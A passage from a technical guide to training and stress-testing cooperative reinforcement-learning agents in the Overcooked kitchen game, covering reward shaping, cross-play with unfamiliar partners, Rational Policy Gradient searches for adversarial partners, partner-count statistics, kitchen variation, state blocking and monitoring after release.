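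An entry that labels a partner "cooperative" without listing a payoff is a warning sign, because the partner may still have private costs. This step uses only reasoning, but it determines which later tests are worth running.

### Choose the reward and record it

Next, the designer trains several runs on the task reward alone and checks each run's self-play score. If nearly all the runs deliver nothing, the reward is too sparse for the training method. If a few succeed, training more runs may be simpler than adding rewards, as long as the designer reports how many failed. Starting with the task reward alone avoids accidentally steering agents towards a role, though this is an argument rather than a measured result. The comparison in *CooT* suggests that the task reward alone will often not be enough in crowded kitchens.

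If learning fails, the designer can add shaping in three ways, which can be combined:

- Potential-based shaping rests on a proof, but one that does not cover which convention the agents learn.
- Annealed rewards are common practice in Overcooked, but nobody seems to have shown that annealing itself helps with new partners.
- Varying the shaping across runs has the most direct support, from the tests by Powell and colleagues with unfamiliar partners.

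The training record should include every reward weight, which agents received each reward, the annealing schedule and the discarded runs. Without this record, nobody can later build test partners that were trained on different rewards.

Two problems can appear at this stage. If the delivery score collapses as the shaping weight reaches zero, the agents still depended on the shaping rewards. If both cooks keep waiting at a full pot with onions in hand, they are competing for the same role, perhaps because each earned points for its own onions. Training them further with no shaping and more exploration would help show whether they can unlearn this habit.

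### Test with unfamiliar partners

Self-play and cross-play scores come first because they need no new partners. But agreement between agents trained with different random seeds can be misleading. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of five self-play agents. The groups differed only in how strongly training encouraged random choices. In Forced Coordination, agents in the same group often learned the same strategy, but the two groups were completely incompatible. The cross-play test should therefore include agents trained with different settings as well as different seeds.

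Next, the agent should meet partners trained on other rewards. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes random reward shaping as a way to give partners hidden biases like those people have. The agent should then meet a partner that stands still, in a kitchen where one cook can do everything. If the agent and its partner may have different interests, the agent should also meet a partner trained to maximise its own return.

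Replacing the agent with a simple baseline can also help show how much it contributes to the team's score. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) compared their best agent with one that never moved and one that acted at random, pairing each with the same skilled partners. The trained agent often did only slightly better than the random one, so its partners may have earned most of the score.

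The table lists the main signs of failure. The last column separates signs that researchers have observed from those that rest on reasoning.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Useful check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-play score, low cross-play score | Private conventions | Compare routes, pots and roles across runs | Seen in Overcooked and the lever game |
| Both agents contest one role | Both learned the same job, or shaping favours it | Swap positions and count each agent's actions | Reasoning from the pot-and-dish game |
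| One agent idle | Free-riding, or caution learned early in training | Pair two idle agents from different runs | Seen in Qu and colleagues' kitchen |
| No soup beside a motionless partner | Agent waits for the other half of the work | Confirm that one cook can finish alone | Reasoning |
| Good scores but ignored offers of help | Agent works alone | Count useful exchanges | Seen by Biswas and colleagues |
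| Partner gains while the agent loses | Exploitation | Record both returns | Seen in Pong and Trust-and-Split |

The best signs of poor coordination depend on the kitchen layout. Collisions are informative in the narrow loop of Coordination Ring. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes passing onions across the middle counter as an efficient strategy in Counter Circuit, so onions that nobody picks up are a better sign there than collisions.

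Tests with people should follow, since they are slow and expensive and the earlier tests will catch many of the same faults.

### Why a hostile partner can be a poor test

One way to search for more damaging partners is to freeze the agent and train a partner to lower its score. This works in competitive games, where hurting the opponent is part of playing well, but in a cooperative game the partner can lower the score by simply ruining the task.

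In a small game modelled on one by Lauffer and colleagues, an agent and its partner play cooks circling a counter. They earn 1 point if they go the same way and 0 if they collide. The partner can also block the corridor, in which case both lose 1 point. A partner trained to lower the score always blocks, so no agent can do well with it, and a flexible agent scores the same as a rigid one.

Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner acts against its own interest in the original game. They propose that a test partner must be rational, meaning that its behaviour is the best response to at least one partner it could have. If $\pi$ is the frozen agent, $\sigma$ the test partner and $\mu$ some other partner, the search becomes

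$$\min_{\mu} J(\pi,\sigma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma \in BR(\mu).$$

In the small game, blocking is never a best response, but going anticlockwise is a best response to an anticlockwise partner. If the tested agent always goes clockwise, the search therefore returns an anticlockwise partner. The agent could fix this failure. An agent that chose each direction half the time would average 0.5 with either rational partner, and one that watched its partner first might do better.

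### How Rational Policy Gradient works

Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) carries out this search with an additional agent, called a manipulator, which takes the place of $\mu$. Each round has three stages:

1. The test partner practises with the manipulator and learns to raise the score they share.
2. The updated test partner plays with the frozen agent.
3. The manipulator changes its behaviour so that the test partner's next round of learning will make it score lower with the frozen agent.

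In the corridor game, the manipulator would go anticlockwise. The test partner would follow, because going the same way as the manipulator earns points, and then collide with the clockwise agent. The test partner never receives a reward for doing harm.

A test partner trained only with its manipulator might behave oddly with any other agent, in which case a low score would show little about the agent being tested. The researchers therefore also train the partner with the frozen agent, giving this training a small weight (0.1 in Overcooked). SRPO instead limits sabotage through the penalty on its adversary.

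The rationality condition does not always rule out sabotage. If the manipulator permanently blocks the only stack of plates, every policy earns zero with it, so every policy is a best response, including sabotage. RPG is unlikely to produce this situation in practice, because a test partner that earns zero whatever it does has nothing to learn from. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their method always ends with rational partners. It is therefore sensible to check that any damaging partner scores well with at least one competent agent.

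### What the searches found

In Cramped Room, a small open kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues tested a self-play agent that scored 240 with its training partner. RPG found a partner with which the agent scored 4.6, or roughly one soup every four episodes instead of 12 per episode. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but this partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move.

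Another test used a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and earn 1 point if they meet with matching colours. In this version, neither agent could see where the other was. The researchers ran three searches against each tested agent. The plain search looked for a partner that lowered the score. One RPG search did the same but added the rationality condition, and the other looked for a partner with which a second learner did well but the tested agent did badly.

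| How the tested agent trained | Training score | Plain search | RPG, lowest score | RPG, largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a partner pushed to differ from it | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against the lowest-score search | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against the largest-shortfall search | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The plain search reduced every agent's score to zero, so its results could not be used to compare them. The lowest-score RPG search found almost nothing wrong with the self-play agent, but the shortfall search reduced that agent's score to 0.16. A designer who had run only the lowest-score search would have approved a very fragile agent. Failing to find a damaging partner is therefore weak evidence of safety, and using more than one kind of search is worthwhile.

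Sabotage can also spoil a pool of partners meant to be varied. Two earlier methods train agents to score well with themselves and badly with each other. In Cramped Room, their agents scored 220 and 240 in self-play but about 2 in cross-play, because they stood in front of the plates to stop their partners from finishing. Those scores could be mistaken for a sign of incompatible strategies. With manipulators, agents trained for the same purpose scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little variety. That seems too strong, since they also found two incompatible directions of travel there in their own search, and the new agents may have learned to cope with both.

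Adding manipulators made this kind of training about three times slower. Estimating how they affect another agent's learning also requires large batches of experience.

None of these methods is needed when the partner is trained to maximise its own return, because it then has no incentive to ruin a task that rewards it.

### How many partners are enough?

Suppose an agent meets 30 partners and does acceptably with all of them. If a fraction $p$ of all possible partners would make it fail, the chance of seeing no failures among $n$ independently drawn partners is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

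$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 30 partners, this gives 9.5 per cent, so the agent might still fail with almost one partner in ten. Reducing the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 partners. A single failure among 30 would raise the limit to about 15 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the designer decided what counts as a failure before the test, for example a best-response proximity below 0.5. Here $n$ is the number of partners, not episodes, so playing 100 games with each of 30 partners makes the result for each partner more reliable but leaves $n$ at 30. If the 30 partners are six saved versions from each of five training runs, they may be worth little more than five independent partners, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of 45 per cent.

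The result also applies only to the kinds of partner the designer sampled. If the 30 consist of ten people, ten robots and ten idle partners, the limit for each group is 26 per cent. A partner found by a search does not belong in the count, since the search picked it for being difficult. Such a partner shows that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

The designer can then release the agent, limit where it works or train it again. An agent that copes with varied cooperative partners but loses heavily to profit-seeking ones might still be suitable for a family kitchen. Whether it is suitable depends on how much harm a failure would do, which cannot be determined from test scores.

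### Changing the kitchens instead of the reward

If an agent learns the task but fails with new partners, varying the training environment may help more than changing the reward. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but changed the kitchen in every episode. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters around them, for up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ combinations. Because the pots keep moving, an agent can't rely on a rule like "I use the top pot" and has to learn rules that depend on what it sees.

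Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of training, then tested their agents there with partners from other runs. On average, these agents scored higher than agents trained in those kitchens by fictitious co-play or by E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained by those two methods scored zero.

Eighty people also played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) agents scored higher with them than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents. People nevertheless gave the best ratings on all seven questions about cooperation to the CEC agents, which also had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents yield to their partners, which lowers the score when a person has a poor plan. Ranking agents only by soups delivered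 would therefore place E3T above the agents that people preferred.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues dispute how far the method generalises, arguing that the generator starts from the walls of the test kitchens. When they retrained the agents and tested them in 32 other layouts, the agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 episodes. They call this analysis preliminary, but it is a good reason to test agents in the kind of kitchen where they will work.

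Varying both kitchens and partners can work less well than varying kitchens alone. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner actions to CEC, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) addresses this problem by varying the kitchens both when creating the partners and when training the final agent.

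### State blocking

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gets some of the same variety without changing the kitchen. It trains partners with a penalty for coming close to a chosen state, such as a cook standing in a particular corner. They still have to deliver soup, so they learn another way to do it. The final agent trains on the normal reward, half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, and is never given the state its partner is avoiding.

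Some states are essential. A partner that avoided the plates, for example, would be useless. The method therefore estimates how much each block reduces expected return, $\Delta V$, and chooses states with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, so every state is equally likely to be chosen at first, but by the end a block that lowers the return by three points more than another is about 20 times less likely.

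The table shows average cross-play scores from ten runs of each method.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State blocking also did best with partners trained by other methods. In a study with 40 people, it scored highest in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers tuned its penalty separately for each kitchen. CEC was also at a disadvantage, because its agents are meant for kitchens they have not trained in.

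Another comparison in the paper is more useful for deciding what to change. In Counter Circuit, training without the blocked partners reduced the cross-play score from 168 to 38, and training without copies of the final agent reduced it to 69. This is direct evidence that the choice of training partners can matter a great deal even when the agent's own reward stays the same. All these agents received the usual intermediate rewards in training, so the experiment does not show whether state blocking would work with delivery rewards alone.

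No experiment has varied the reward, the partners and the kitchens together, so their effects can't be ranked. It is reasonable to change the reward if agents can't do the task with their training partners, and to change the partners or kitchens if they can do it only with those partners.

### If agents go on learning after release

All the tests described so far apply to an agent that has stopped learning. Once an agent resumes learning, each update produces an untested policy, and its experience comes from whichever partners it happens to meet.

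Further training can unintentionally make agents less robust. Jha and colleagues trained copies of their CEC agents for another 100 million steps, each in a single kitchen. Cross-play scores improved in the standard kitchens but fell in the 100 generated kitchens. A household robot could adapt to one family and become harder for visitors to work with, although the experiment changed the kitchen, not the partner.

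A partner may also deliberately steer an agent's learning, as RPG's manipulators do by choosing what another agent will find rewarding to learn. They have access to the other agent's learning process, which an outsider would usually lack, but the shaper in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments exploited a learner by trial and error.

None of these studies followed agents after release, so the following advice is based on reasoning. The designer should keep a set of test partners that the agent never trains with, and test each update with them before releasing it. If an update makes the agent fail with 10 per cent of partners, a set of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it fails with 1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. Some of the test partners should be replaced periodically, because designers who keep only the updates that pass will gradually fit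 the agent to the test.

Between updates, the designer can monitor the agent's and each partner's returns, how they divide the work, and how often they block each other. A steady rise in one partner's return while the agent's falls would suggest exploitation. When rewards are rare, returns may take too long to show this, so behaviors such as unreturned help or long idle periods are better early signs. Limiting how much the agent can learn from any one partner also helps, as does keeping the last tested version ready to restore.
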